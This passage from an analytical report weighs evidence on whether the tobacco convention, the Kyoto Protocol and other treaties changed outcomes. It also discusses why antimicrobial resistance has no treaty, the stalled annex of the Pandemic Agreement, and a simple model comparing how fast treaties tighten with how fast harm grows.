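### Interrupted time series analysis

Interrupted time series analysis compares countries with their own past rather than with countries outside the treaty. The researcher fits a trend to the years before the treaty, extends it, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. The figures below are invented.

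| | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 2,000 |
| 2003, treaty adopted | 1,800 |
| 2013, if the fall of 20 a year continues | 1,600 |
| 2013, actual | 1,500 |

If consumption fell by 300 after the treaty but would have fallen by 200 had the existing trend continued, the treaty's estimated effect is a reduction of 100. This effect can appear as a sudden drop at the start, a steeper fall from year to year, or both.

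The estimated effect depends heavily on which earlier years the researcher uses. If consumption was 1,500 in 1970, it rose 300 by 2003, or about 9 a year. A straight line through those two points reaches about 1,890 in 2013, so the estimated effect becomes 390 instead of 100. The method also cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effect of anything else that began at about the same time, such as a recession or a new tax.

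### Cigarette sales in 71 countries

Hoffman's team wanted data that would show any sudden change in cigarette consumption, so fourteen research assistants searched for figures on cigarette production, trade and sales in 214 countries. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting dataset, which covers over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption.

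The team then tested whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after 2003. In its fitted model, consumption per adult was growing by about 22 cigarettes a year in the early 1970s, and this figure fell by 1.67 every year. Consumption therefore began to fall in the mid-1980s, and by 2003 it was falling by about 33 cigarettes a year. The counterfactual assumes that the decline would have kept steepening, to about 49 a year by 2013. This is a strict standard, because even a steady decline of 33 a year would count as a slowdown.

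Just after 2003, the yearly fall in cigarette consumption was about 24 cigarettes smaller than the model projected, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 1 cigarette larger to 49 smaller. Hoffman and colleagues therefore found no significant change in the rate of decline.

A second method forecast cigarette consumption in 70 countries from their economies, political systems, tobacco industries and levels of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast, but the difference had to exceed 364 to be statistically significant. That is a wide margin, given that the average American adult smoked 1,235 cigarettes in 2010, and a real reduction of 200 or 300 could have gone undetected.

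By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more than predicted. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that European Union rules led new members to adopt strict laws, while rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in Asia. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, in which case the convention could have done some harm there.

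The figure of 1,000 is hard to believe as an effect of the treaty. German adults smoked about 1,200 cigarettes each in 2010 and British adults fewer than 900, so the forecast for such countries must have been far above what people actually smoked. The time series method showed no significant change in high-income countries as a group, but a faster decline in Europe.

### Young smokers in 170 countries

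Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favourable result with the same general method. They looked at smokers aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25 and young people respond more to prices, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 had quit. For each country, they compared the ten years before ratification with the ten years after.

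In the 170 countries outside China, 12.5% of people under 25 smoked in the year of ratification and 11.2% did ten years later. The later rate was 7.5% below the level projected from the earlier trend (interval 4.5% to 10.6%). There were 24 million fewer young smokers than projected, but the interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. About 2 million more people in the older group had quit.

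The largest reductions were in low-income countries, where Paraje and colleagues estimate that youth smoking was 36.8% below its projected level. This estimate looks too high. The actual rate was 8.7% ten years before ratification, 8.6% at ratification and 8.2% ten years later. For the estimate to be right, the rate would have had to rise to about 12% or 13% without ratification, after barely moving for a decade. The projection comes from a cubic curve, which can fit past data closely but swing up or down when extended beyond them. The estimate of 24 million also relies on a cubic curve. The 7.5% figure comes from a simpler curve and has a much narrower interval, which makes it the more reliable of the two.

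### Why the tobacco studies disagree

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers aged 10–24; quitting at 45–59 |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, plus China separately |
| Main start date | Adoption in 2003 | Each country's ratification |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| Data | Sales, production and trade | Surveys, with modelled figures for missing years |
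| World result | No faster decline | Youth smoking 7.5% below trend |
| High-income countries | Over 1,000 cigarettes below forecast | Youth smoking 11.5% above trend |
| Poorer countries | Over 500 cigarettes above forecast | Youth smoking below trend, most of all in low-income countries |

The two world results are compatible. People who started smoking long before the treaty buy most of the cigarettes, so a fall in the number of teenagers who start smoking hardly affects total sales for many years. The number of smokers can also fall while those who remain smoke more.

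Hoffman and colleagues repeated their analysis without China and still found no acceleration, so China explains less than one might expect. It has about a third of the world's smokers, and state-owned companies sell most of its tobacco. Smoking among Chinese under-25s rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% ten years later, so including China would have weakened the favourable result.

Paraje and colleagues criticise the choice of 2003 as a start date, because only five countries ratified that year and the treaty bound nobody until 2005. Hoffman and colleagues had also tested 1999, when they say negotiations began, and the year the convention took effect in each country. Neither changed the result. But the test based on each country's own date compared only the three years before with the three years after, which is too short a period to detect a slow change in habits. Paraje and colleagues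 also argue that smoking in the 1970s should have little influence on the trend used to judge a treaty three decades later.

The most serious conflict between the studies is their opposite results by income, and differences in the samples account for some of it. Hoffman's 71 countries include only five low-income ones, compared with 21 in the other study. Hoffman's averages also weight countries by population, so China and India dominate the poorer group. But these differences don't explain why high-income countries did better than expected in one study and worse in the other. Both results could occur in a high-income country where adult sales fell but youth smoking persisted, or they could come from unreliable projections in both studies.

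In 23 countries, tax as a share of the price of the best-selling brand rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012. Youth smoking there ended up 21.8% below trend, compared with 7.1% in 137 countries with smaller rises or none. But the convention recommends higher taxes without requiring them, and governments that raise them a lot probably take smoking more seriously in other ways too. The comparison therefore has its own selection problem, which Paraje and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say it does not directly show that the taxes worked.

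The two teams also disagree about whether the survey data are suitable. The data come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which collected 3,625 national surveys and used a statistical model to estimate smoking in the years and countries without one. Hoffman's team rejects such data for identifying a treaty's effect. If a country has surveys in 2003 and 2010 and smoking drops suddenly in 2006, the model spreads the drop over the whole gap, so nobody can see when it happened. Smoothing also removes the ordinary ups and downs used to judge how uncertain a trend is, so a change can look more certain than it is.

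Paraje and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing could affect their estimates. They repeated the analysis for 65 countries with more surveys and got similar results, which helps, although the figures for those countries went through the same model. Smoothing hides sudden jumps more than gradual change over ten years. Hoffman and colleagues also found that the modelled data broadly agreed with their own on levels and trends in the five largest markets. Their sales data have gaps too, because sales data don't include smuggled cigarettes and the team left out loose tobacco.

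Together, the two studies moderately support the view that youth smoking outside China fell faster after ratification, but they do not support the claim that the convention reduced world cigarette consumption. Neither study can separate the treaty's effect from those of other measures in the same period, including a WHO programme launched in 2008 to help governments carry out the treaty.

### Kyoto's effect on emissions

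Kyoto gives researchers a comparison group, because only developed countries had emission targets. But the countries without targets were very different. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) tried to solve this by using membership of the International Criminal Court, because governments that joined the court were more likely to accept Kyoto targets, and joining should not in itself affect emissions. If emissions fell in the countries whose court membership predicted a target, the target is a more likely cause than some hidden economic difference. This inference is weaker if governments that support international courts also tend to support wind power, with or without Kyoto.

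Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But they found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything people in the country use, including imports. If a country emits 7 million tonnes less at home but imports goods whose production emits 7 million tonnes more, total emissions are unchanged. In an earlier draft, they reported that the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. In a separate study of trade between pairs of countries, they found that the carbon in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8%.

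*International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) reports that the 7% estimate uses data for 1995–2007. The targets applied only from 2008, so any effect must have come from governments and companies preparing for them.

Almer and Winkler argue that estimates of this kind rest on a faulty comparison. Many of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions in countries with targets to the change in countries without them. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. If emissions would have grown by 5% in rich countries and 30% in developing ones without Kyoto, the method wrongly counts the 25-point difference as the treaty's effect. Emissions in countries without targets were in fact already growing faster before 1997.

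Almer and Winkler instead used synthetic controls, which are weighted averages of places without targets. Suppose a weighted average of Ohio and Texas had closely followed Canada's emissions from 1980 until Canada ratified in 2002. The same average after 2002 would estimate Canada's emissions without Kyoto. They did this for 15 Western countries, using either American states or the richer countries without targets. To judge each result, they ran the same calculation for 19 places without targets and counted the country's effect as significant only if it stood out more than all 19 of those results.

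No country showed a significant and lasting reduction in emissions. The only significant reduction was in Belgium in 2005, when emissions were 12% below the forecast. Results were similar when Almer and Winkler counted from Kyoto's adoption in 1997 or from 2004, just before it came into force. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017), finds "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

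Their method has trouble detecting moderate effects, however. Portugal's emissions were 17% below one forecast in three different years, and even that was not statistically significant, so a 7% reduction in a single country could easily go unnoticed. Some of the controls also seem poor matches. In the comparison with American states, Norway's emissions in 2010 were 77% above the forecast, a statistically significant difference that nobody attributes to Kyoto.

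A variant of the method, generalised synthetic controls, gives a more favourable answer. It estimates how shocks that hit many countries at once affect each of them, and Maamoun (2019) used it in *The Kyoto protocol* to forecast what emissions would have been without the treaty. In Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun puts the reduction at about 7% and says the world would have been worse off without the protocol, even though its targets were not ambitious enough. Ralph Winkler says in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful* that any reductions were minimal, but that a definitive answer is impossible.

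In the newest estimate, Nguyen and colleagues compare early and late ratifiers among 197 countries. They find that ratifying Kyoto reduced emissions, while the effect of the second round of targets is unclear. But they treat China as a full participant from 2002, although it had no target. They also write that every country ratified the protocol, but the United States never did. Their result is therefore of little use for judging the effect of binding targets.

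The effect of a specific policy is easier to measure than that of a treaty. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, compared emissions in different sectors and estimated that the EU's carbon market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8%. That is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. How much of it was due to Kyoto depends on whether the EU would have created the market without the treaty.

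The best-known estimates range from no detectable effect to a 7% cut in domestic emissions. The effect on the atmosphere was probably smaller, because production moved abroad.

### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman's team also asked whether treaties work in general, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact with statistics. Only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier.

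Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime issues and security), the combined studies found no significant effect. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN convention on children's rights was even associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaches have few consequences.

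The team looked at four ways of holding governments to account: complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects.

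Studies that measured a treaty's impact from its signing found larger effects than those that started from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that treaties work mainly through norms and the attention negotiations attract, less through later legal obligation. This partly supports the transformationalists, who expect contact between governments to change what those governments want. But transformationalists expect the change to build up over years of membership, and the review found the opposite pattern.

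That pattern has other explanations. Governments often sign a treaty when they are already changing policy, and a study that starts from the signing may count that change as an effect of the treaty. A study that starts from entry into force puts the same change in its "before" period. The result on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply. Poirier and Hoffman present enforcement only as the most promising option and ask for better research.

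The way the team combined the studies may also be one reason trade treaties stand out. The team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Studies of trade often cover thousands of pairs of countries, so even a modest effect can produce a high z-statistic.

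Several human rights studies measure governments' conduct with scores based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2018), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write these reports have become stricter over time, so a government can get a worse score without behaving any worse. After correcting for this, he found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better conduct. His argument affects the findings on human rights much more than those on emissions or smoking, which researchers measure using physical quantities or surveys.

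### Evidence on framework conventions

The review does not test framework conventions as a type. Its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by subject, enforcement, outcome, number of countries and study method. Poirier and Hoffman's results do not separate treaties that set their obligations at the start from those that leave them for later. A convention without numerical limits and a protocol with them can both count as environmental treaties.

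The Kyoto studies evaluate a protocol with binding targets, and there is no comparable estimate for the climate convention behind it. Almost every country joined the convention within a few years, which leaves no useful comparison group of non-members, and because its duties are vague, researchers have no clear date from which to expect a change. The tobacco studies cover a convention with specific duties, so they cannot show what a vaguer one would have achieved. They also cover roughly ten years after adoption or ratification, while supporters of the framework-and-protocol design expect some of the benefit to come later.

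The review is more informative about the usual features of framework conventions. Most provide for reporting and oversight, which were not associated with better results, and few provide for penalties. Most also aim for worldwide membership, while treaties from smaller negotiations seemed to do better. These are associations across very different treaties, but they mean that anyone who expects reporting and regular meetings to be enough needs to show evidence for it. The larger effects at signing are more encouraging for the design, because a convention that keeps producing protocols gives governments several signings, though the climate and tobacco conventions have so far given them few.

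## Why antimicrobial resistance has political declarations and no treaty

Antimicrobial resistance also builds up over decades, but governments have never negotiated a convention on it. They have relied on an action plan and two political declarations, so their record gives some idea of what happens without a treaty.

An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and spares resistant ones, which then multiply with less competition. Every dose therefore favours resistant strains a little, even when the patient needs it. So do the antibiotics that farmers give to animals, sometimes only to prevent disease or speed up growth. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, and resistant bacteria cross borders with people, animals, food and water. Whoever uses a dose gets the full benefit but bears only a tiny part of the lost effectiveness. For this reason, *Exploring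 Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* treats resistance, like climate change, as a common-pool problem.

Resistant bacteria killed an estimated 1.14 million people in 2021 and were associated with 4.71 million deaths, according to Health Policy Watch. The smaller figure counts people who would have survived if the drugs had worked. The larger one counts every death in which a resistant infection played a part, including deaths that a non-resistant infection would also have caused. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reported a forecast of 39 million deaths over 25 years, or about 1.6 million a year, and *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) still uses it. *An international legal framework to address antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Outterson and colleagues, 2015) cited an older forecast of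 10 million deaths a year by 2050 in calling for a treaty. The newer forecast is far lower, though the two cover different infections.

### The declarations of 2016 and 2024

In 2015 the WHO's members adopted a global action plan on antimicrobial resistance and agreed to write national plans within two years. The UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016) called the WHO plan the blueprint for tackling the problem. The General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) added numerical targets.

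| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No target | 10% fewer by 2030 than the 4.95 million associated deaths of 2019 |
| Use in people | "Appropriate" use | At least 70% of antibiotics from the WHO's Access group by 2030 |
| Use in farming | "Appropriate" use | "Strive to meaningfully reduce" it by 2030 |
| Money | "Adequate, predictable and sustained" funding | $100 million, to help at least 60% of countries reach funded plans by 2030 |
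| Follow-up | A temporary coordination group and one report, due in 2018–19 | Reviews every two years and a UN meeting in 2029 |

Even the numerical targets are loose. A 10% cut would bring deaths down to about 4.46 million a year. The estimate for 2021 was already 4.71 million, so nearly half of the cut had apparently happened three years before governments promised it. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies and because measures against Covid-19 had probably also reduced other infections.

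The Access group contains antibiotics for common infections that carry a relatively low risk of resistance. If 50 of every 100 doses worldwide came from this group, the world could raise the share to 70% by adding 70 Access doses for every 100 now used, without cutting any others. The extra doses would help if they went to patients who had lacked these drugs, but total antibiotic use would rise.

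The $100 million is a small sum. About 95 more countries would have to fund their plans to reach the 60% target, so it comes to roughly $1 million each. Governments meant the money to attract other funding, but treating resistant bacterial infections costs up to $412 billion a year, according to the same declaration.

By 2024, 178 countries had written national plans, but only 68% of countries were carrying them out, 52% had a working body to coordinate their ministries, and 11% had set aside money in the national budget. Ministers are due to review progress in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026, after a long delay. Fletcher reports that their draft text puts the share of adequately financed plans at about 10% (*Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). The two funding figures measure slightly different things, but they show no sign that funding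 has improved.

The independent evidence panel is late too. In the 2024 declaration, governments invited four international organisations to establish it in 2025, using existing resources. In November 2026, Global Strategy Lab still expected them to do so "later this year", in *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026). Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, sees the panel as a chance to connect science and policy better. Governments can set up such a panel without a treaty, as they did with the UN's climate science panel in 1988, four years before the climate convention.

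### Obstacles that did not stop other treaties

Both declarations acknowledge that a lack of antimicrobial drugs causes more deaths than resistance does. An agreement therefore has to increase use in some places and reduce it in others. Climate negotiators had a similar problem because poor countries needed more energy, so they gave those countries lighter duties and promises of money. Assigning duties by lists of countries would work less well for antibiotics, because a city pharmacy may sell them without a prescription while a rural clinic in the same country has none. Fletcher cites a study that found persistent overuse in 72% of the countries and territories with data.

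Tobacco negotiators could treat every cigarette as harmful, but antibiotics are useful. Fossil fuels are useful too, and governments still adopted a climate convention, but a power company can replace coal with wind, while a doctor often has no substitute for an antibiotic. A treaty on antibiotics therefore could not aim for a phase-out. It would have to limit unnecessary use, which national sales figures do not reveal. This helps explain why governments have not agreed on strict limits, but not why they lack a framework convention, which would let them postpone those limits.

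Responsibility for antimicrobial resistance is unusually scattered. The WHO deals with human medicine, the Food and Agriculture Organization with farming, the World Organisation for Animal Health with veterinary medicine and UNEP with pollution. Tobacco negotiators could do everything within the WHO. Climate policy also involves several sectors, including energy, transport and farming, but governments dealt with this by creating a separate negotiating committee under the General Assembly, and they could do the same for resistance.

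Meat exporters and drug companies have reasons to oppose limits on antimicrobial sales and use. In 2022, 47 countries endorsed a target of cutting antimicrobial use in animals by 30%, but the General Assembly left it out of the 2024 declaration. Haileyesus Getahun, the first director of the four organisations' joint secretariat, told Medical Brief that this was disappointing. The omission does not show who objected, and three-quarters of UN members had never endorsed the figure. Oil exporters and countries with large cigarette industries fought strict terms in the climate and tobacco treaties and got some of the wording weakened, but they did not prevent either treaty. Drug companies might even support a treaty that paid for research, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, which keeps sales low.

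The Pandemic Agreement is a weaker explanation for the lack of a treaty. Its negotiations began in 2022, so they may have discouraged governments from starting another health treaty in 2024, but they cannot explain why governments chose a declaration over a treaty in 2016. Governments can also negotiate two treaties at once, as they did with the climate and biodiversity conventions completed in 1992, though a small health ministry may struggle to staff both negotiations.

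No single obstacle explains the missing treaty, because climate or tobacco negotiators overcame a version of each. Antimicrobial resistance combines most of them, which may be enough to explain it. A treaty on resistance also seems to have lacked a sponsor. In 1995 the WHO's members formally asked whether a tobacco convention was feasible, while neither declaration on resistance proposes even a study of a treaty. The closest step was a request in 2016 for a "global development and stewardship framework" for antimicrobial drugs, which the 2024 declaration does not mention.

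### The proposed grand bargain

In 2015, Steven Hoffman and colleagues argued that the WHO's action plan would not be enough and that governments needed a legal framework. Hoffman, Susan Rogers Van Katwyk and their colleagues later made proposals to balance access to antimicrobials, conservation of their effectiveness and innovation. These aims depend on one another because wider access speeds up resistance unless use is restrained, patients go untreated if restraint comes without access, and a new antibiotic soon loses its value if people overuse it.

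*Governing the Global Antimicrobial Commons* describes a "grand bargain" in which each provision may disadvantage some party, but the whole package should leave every party better off. A poor country might, for example, restrict sales without a prescription in return for cheaper drugs and money for laboratories. A rich country would pay for this but would benefit because resistance would grow more slowly abroad.

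*Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* describes an agreement that would take much of its design from the Paris Agreement, including national contributions, regular reviews and a global goal. Some duties would apply to every country, some to particular groups and some to single countries. Independent scientists would assess progress.

Governments already have versions of several of these features, including a global goal for reducing deaths, national plans and a review in 2029. A treaty could add a binding duty to report, a regular source of money and a permanent COP. But governments could still promise roughly what they already expected to do, as under the Paris Agreement, and the treaty would have little of the enforcement that Hoffman's own later review found most promising.

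The ozone regime is another possible model. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* notes that governments agreed on the protocol quickly, although CFCs supported American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money. But it credits the agreement partly to an emerging scientific consensus and new American regulations. Resistance is also harder to control than CFC production was, because millions of doctors, pharmacists and farmers decide how to use antibiotics.

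### Declarations and money as the faster option

Supporters of a treaty acknowledge that it would take a long time. *Making Use of Existing International Legal Mechanisms* argues that a single binding agreement would probably work best, but lists the slow pace of international law among the main difficulties. It adds that global health treaties have rarely received the money they need. By contrast, the General Assembly adopted the 2024 declaration eleven days after the leaders' meeting, and no parliament had to ratify it.

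Much of the most useful work is also worth doing without a treaty. The 2024 declaration estimates that vaccines, clean water and better infection control could prevent more than 750,000 deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. A country that builds a hospital water supply gets most of the benefit itself, so it needs money more than commitments from other countries. The case for a binding agreement is stronger where other countries share the benefit, as with limiting the use of last-resort antibiotics or publicly funding new ones.

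But declarations are faster only if funding follows, and so far it mostly has not. *Governing the Global Antimicrobial Commons* treats short-term action and a long-term treaty as complementary, which is reasonable as long as governments do not put off the spending while they negotiate.

### Ten years of declarations and ten years of a convention

| | Resistance, 2016–2026 | Climate convention, 1992–2002 | Tobacco convention, 2003–2013 |
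|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical commitments | In 2024, not binding | In 1997, not yet in force by 2002 | Minimum size of health warnings, binding from the start |
| Later agreements | A second declaration | Kyoto and its detailed rules | Guidelines and one protocol, not yet in force by 2013 |
| Regular meetings under a treaty | None | Annual COP | COP every one or two years |
| Main result by the end | Plans in 178 countries, mostly without their own budget | Regular emissions reports, but rising world emissions | National laws on warnings, smoking and advertising |

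The tobacco convention achieved the most in its first decade, but it contained specific duties from the start. A new treaty on resistance would probably look more like the climate convention. In ten years, that convention produced far more legal rules and institutions than the 2016 declaration did, but neither clearly reduced the harm it addressed.

It is also hard to say how much of the progress on resistance came from the 2016 declaration. The WHO's members had already agreed in 2015 to write national plans, so many of the 178 countries would probably have written one anyway. The declarations became more specific between 2016 and 2024 without a convention, a COP or a protocol. So when promises tighten under a framework convention, the treaty is not necessarily the reason.

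### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Antimicrobial resistance still had no treaty when the WHO's members adopted another health treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. They had negotiated for more than three years to avoid a repeat of the disorganised response to Covid-19. BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reports that they left out how the agreement's central mechanism would work so that they could finish the rest. The agreement is not yet open for signature.

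Through this mechanism, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers should make 20% of these products available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement leaves the system's rules and contracts to an annex.

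Developing countries fear that they will hand over pathogens and then wait for vaccines, as many did during Covid-19. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which countries or regional bodies would keep samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept their terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the samples or data. Some negotiators reply that companies can often get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan answered that finding a sequence elsewhere is not the same as lawful, traceable access.

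The September 2026 talks also left basic definitions and institutions unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists disagreements over which pathogens the PABS system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The World Health Assembly then gave them until its 2027 meeting, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as seeing considerable progress on access and benefits, and reports further rounds planned for January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize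 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated their goal of finishing by May 2027.

The Pandemic Agreement leaves the hardest question for later, much as a framework convention does. But the climate convention entered into force while governments were still arguing about emission limits, whereas under the resolution of the World Health Assembly (2025), the Pandemic Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects developing countries from a treaty that takes effect without the benefits they want, but it also lets one unresolved subject hold up everything else. When the ninth round opened, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that they needed a system that works and that they could strengthen with experience, not a perfect one. Transformationalists make the same argument for weak first treaties.

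No government can yet ratify the Pandemic Agreement, so its duties on preventing outbreaks, strengthening health systems and sharing technology bind nobody, and its COP cannot meet. Even after the annex is adopted, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force (PAHO, 2025). Greenup and Morich (2025) warn in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years. The tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, an annex adopted in May 2027 would bring the agreement into force in early 2029, nearly four years after its own adoption.

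## When gradual tightening is fast enough

Waiting until 2029 for the Pandemic Agreement will do no harm if no pandemic comes first. Any treaty that leaves its strict rules for later carries a similar risk. The case for starting weak holds only if the rules tighten before the harm is irreversible, which depends on how fast governments negotiate and how fast the harm grows.

### How long the next agreement takes

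The table gives the dates when each convention and a later agreement under it took effect. Most of the dates come from the United Nations treaty database. Two of the protocols belong to the biodiversity convention signed at the 1992 Earth Summit. The Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, and the Nagoya Protocol covers access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them.

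| Later agreement | Convention in force | Agreement adopted | Agreement in force | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1988 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 0.3 |
| Cartagena Protocol | December 1993 | January 2000 | September 2003 | 9.7 |
| Kyoto Protocol | March 1994 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 10.9 |
| Tobacco protocol | February 2005 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 13.6 |
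| Nagoya Protocol | December 1993 | October 2010 | October 2014 | 20.8 |
| Paris Agreement | March 1994 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 22.6 |

Montreal's figure makes the ozone parties look faster than they were. Governments had already adopted the protocol when the Vienna Convention took effect on 22 September 1988, the date given in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990). Counting from the convention's adoption in 1985, the delay was 3.8 years. Kyoto's delay was 12.8 years on the same basis, so the ozone parties were still much faster.

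The figures for Nagoya and Paris err in the other direction, because each was its convention's second major agreement. Nagoya took effect 11.1 years after Cartagena, and Paris 11.7 years after Kyoto. So outside the ozone regime, the gap between one binding agreement and the next has been roughly 10 to 14 years.

The share of delay due to ratification varies by treaty. Ratification took 7.2 of Kyoto's 10.9 years, but less than a year for Paris once governments had agreed on a text. Cartagena had 103 signatures by June 2001, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, but took two more years to enter into force. Talks on the tobacco protocol began two years after the convention took effect, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. Negotiation then took about five years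 and ratification nearly six.

### A model of steady harm

A simple model shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a harm accumulates at 1 unit a year and becomes irreversible when the total reaches 30. Governments can follow one of three paths, with every cut measured as a percentage of the starting rate.

| Path | Cuts | Total harm | Reaches 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Weak start that tightens | None for 5 years, then 1% a year, rising by one point every 5 years | 23.2 | Never |
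| (b) Weak start that never tightens | None for 5 years, then 1% a year | 54.5 | In year 35 |
| (c) Strong treaty later | None for 12 years, then 5% a year | 21.5 | Never |

On path (c), the first 12 years add 12 units of harm. The yearly harm then falls to 0.95, 0.90 and so on, reaching zero 20 years later and adding another 9.5 units. On path (a), the cuts start seven years earlier but are so small at first that its total is slightly higher.

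The two paths have nearly equal totals, so the choice between them depends on how long the strong treaty would take. Each extra year of waiting adds 1 unit. If the strong treaty came after 14 years instead of 12, its total would be 23.5 and the weak start would be slightly better. The strong treaty could take up to 20 years and still keep the total below 30.

Tightening matters much more than starting early. Delaying all of path (a) by five years adds only 5 units and leaves the total at about 28, still below the limit. Removing the tightening, which turns (a) into (b), adds 31 units.

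Path (a) also assumes a new round every five years, as under the Paris Agreement. Most protocols have taken at least twice as long. If the intervals in (a) were ten years instead of five, the total would be 34.5 and would pass 30 in year 35, the same year as on the path that never tightens. A treaty can therefore tighten at every round and still fail because the rounds are too far apart.

### Harm that doubles

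Now suppose the yearly harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. The first five years add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, so the total reaches 31 in year 5, before path (a) has made any cut. Path (c) does not start for another seven years.

Modest measures hardly help here. A treaty that halved the harm from the first day would delay irreversible harm by only one year. The delay would be the same if the harm became irreversible at 60 instead of 30.

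This suggests a general test that compares the time between rounds with the time the yearly harm takes to double. If rounds are *R* years apart and the harm doubles every *D* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) between rounds. To return it to its level at the previous round, governments have to cut it by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*R*/*D*).

| Time between rounds | Growth in yearly harm | Cut needed to undo the growth |
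|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the doubling time | 1.2 times | 16% |
| Equal to the doubling time | 2 times | 50% |
| Twice the doubling time | 4 times | 75% |
| Five times the doubling time | 32 times | 97% |

Climate change does quite well on this test. At the 1.7% yearly growth that Carbon Brief reports for 1990–2015, emissions double in about 41 years. They grow by a fifth over an 11-year round, and a 17% cut would undo that growth. The rounds were frequent enough that they could have kept emissions level, but governments agreed to too little in each, and for too few countries. Level emissions would still not have been enough, because the total in the air would have kept rising.

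At the other extreme, no conference of the parties can meet often enough to keep up with an epidemic that doubles every week, so rules help only if they are in force before the outbreak. The same could be true of some risks from AI.

### Reversibility, thresholds and learning

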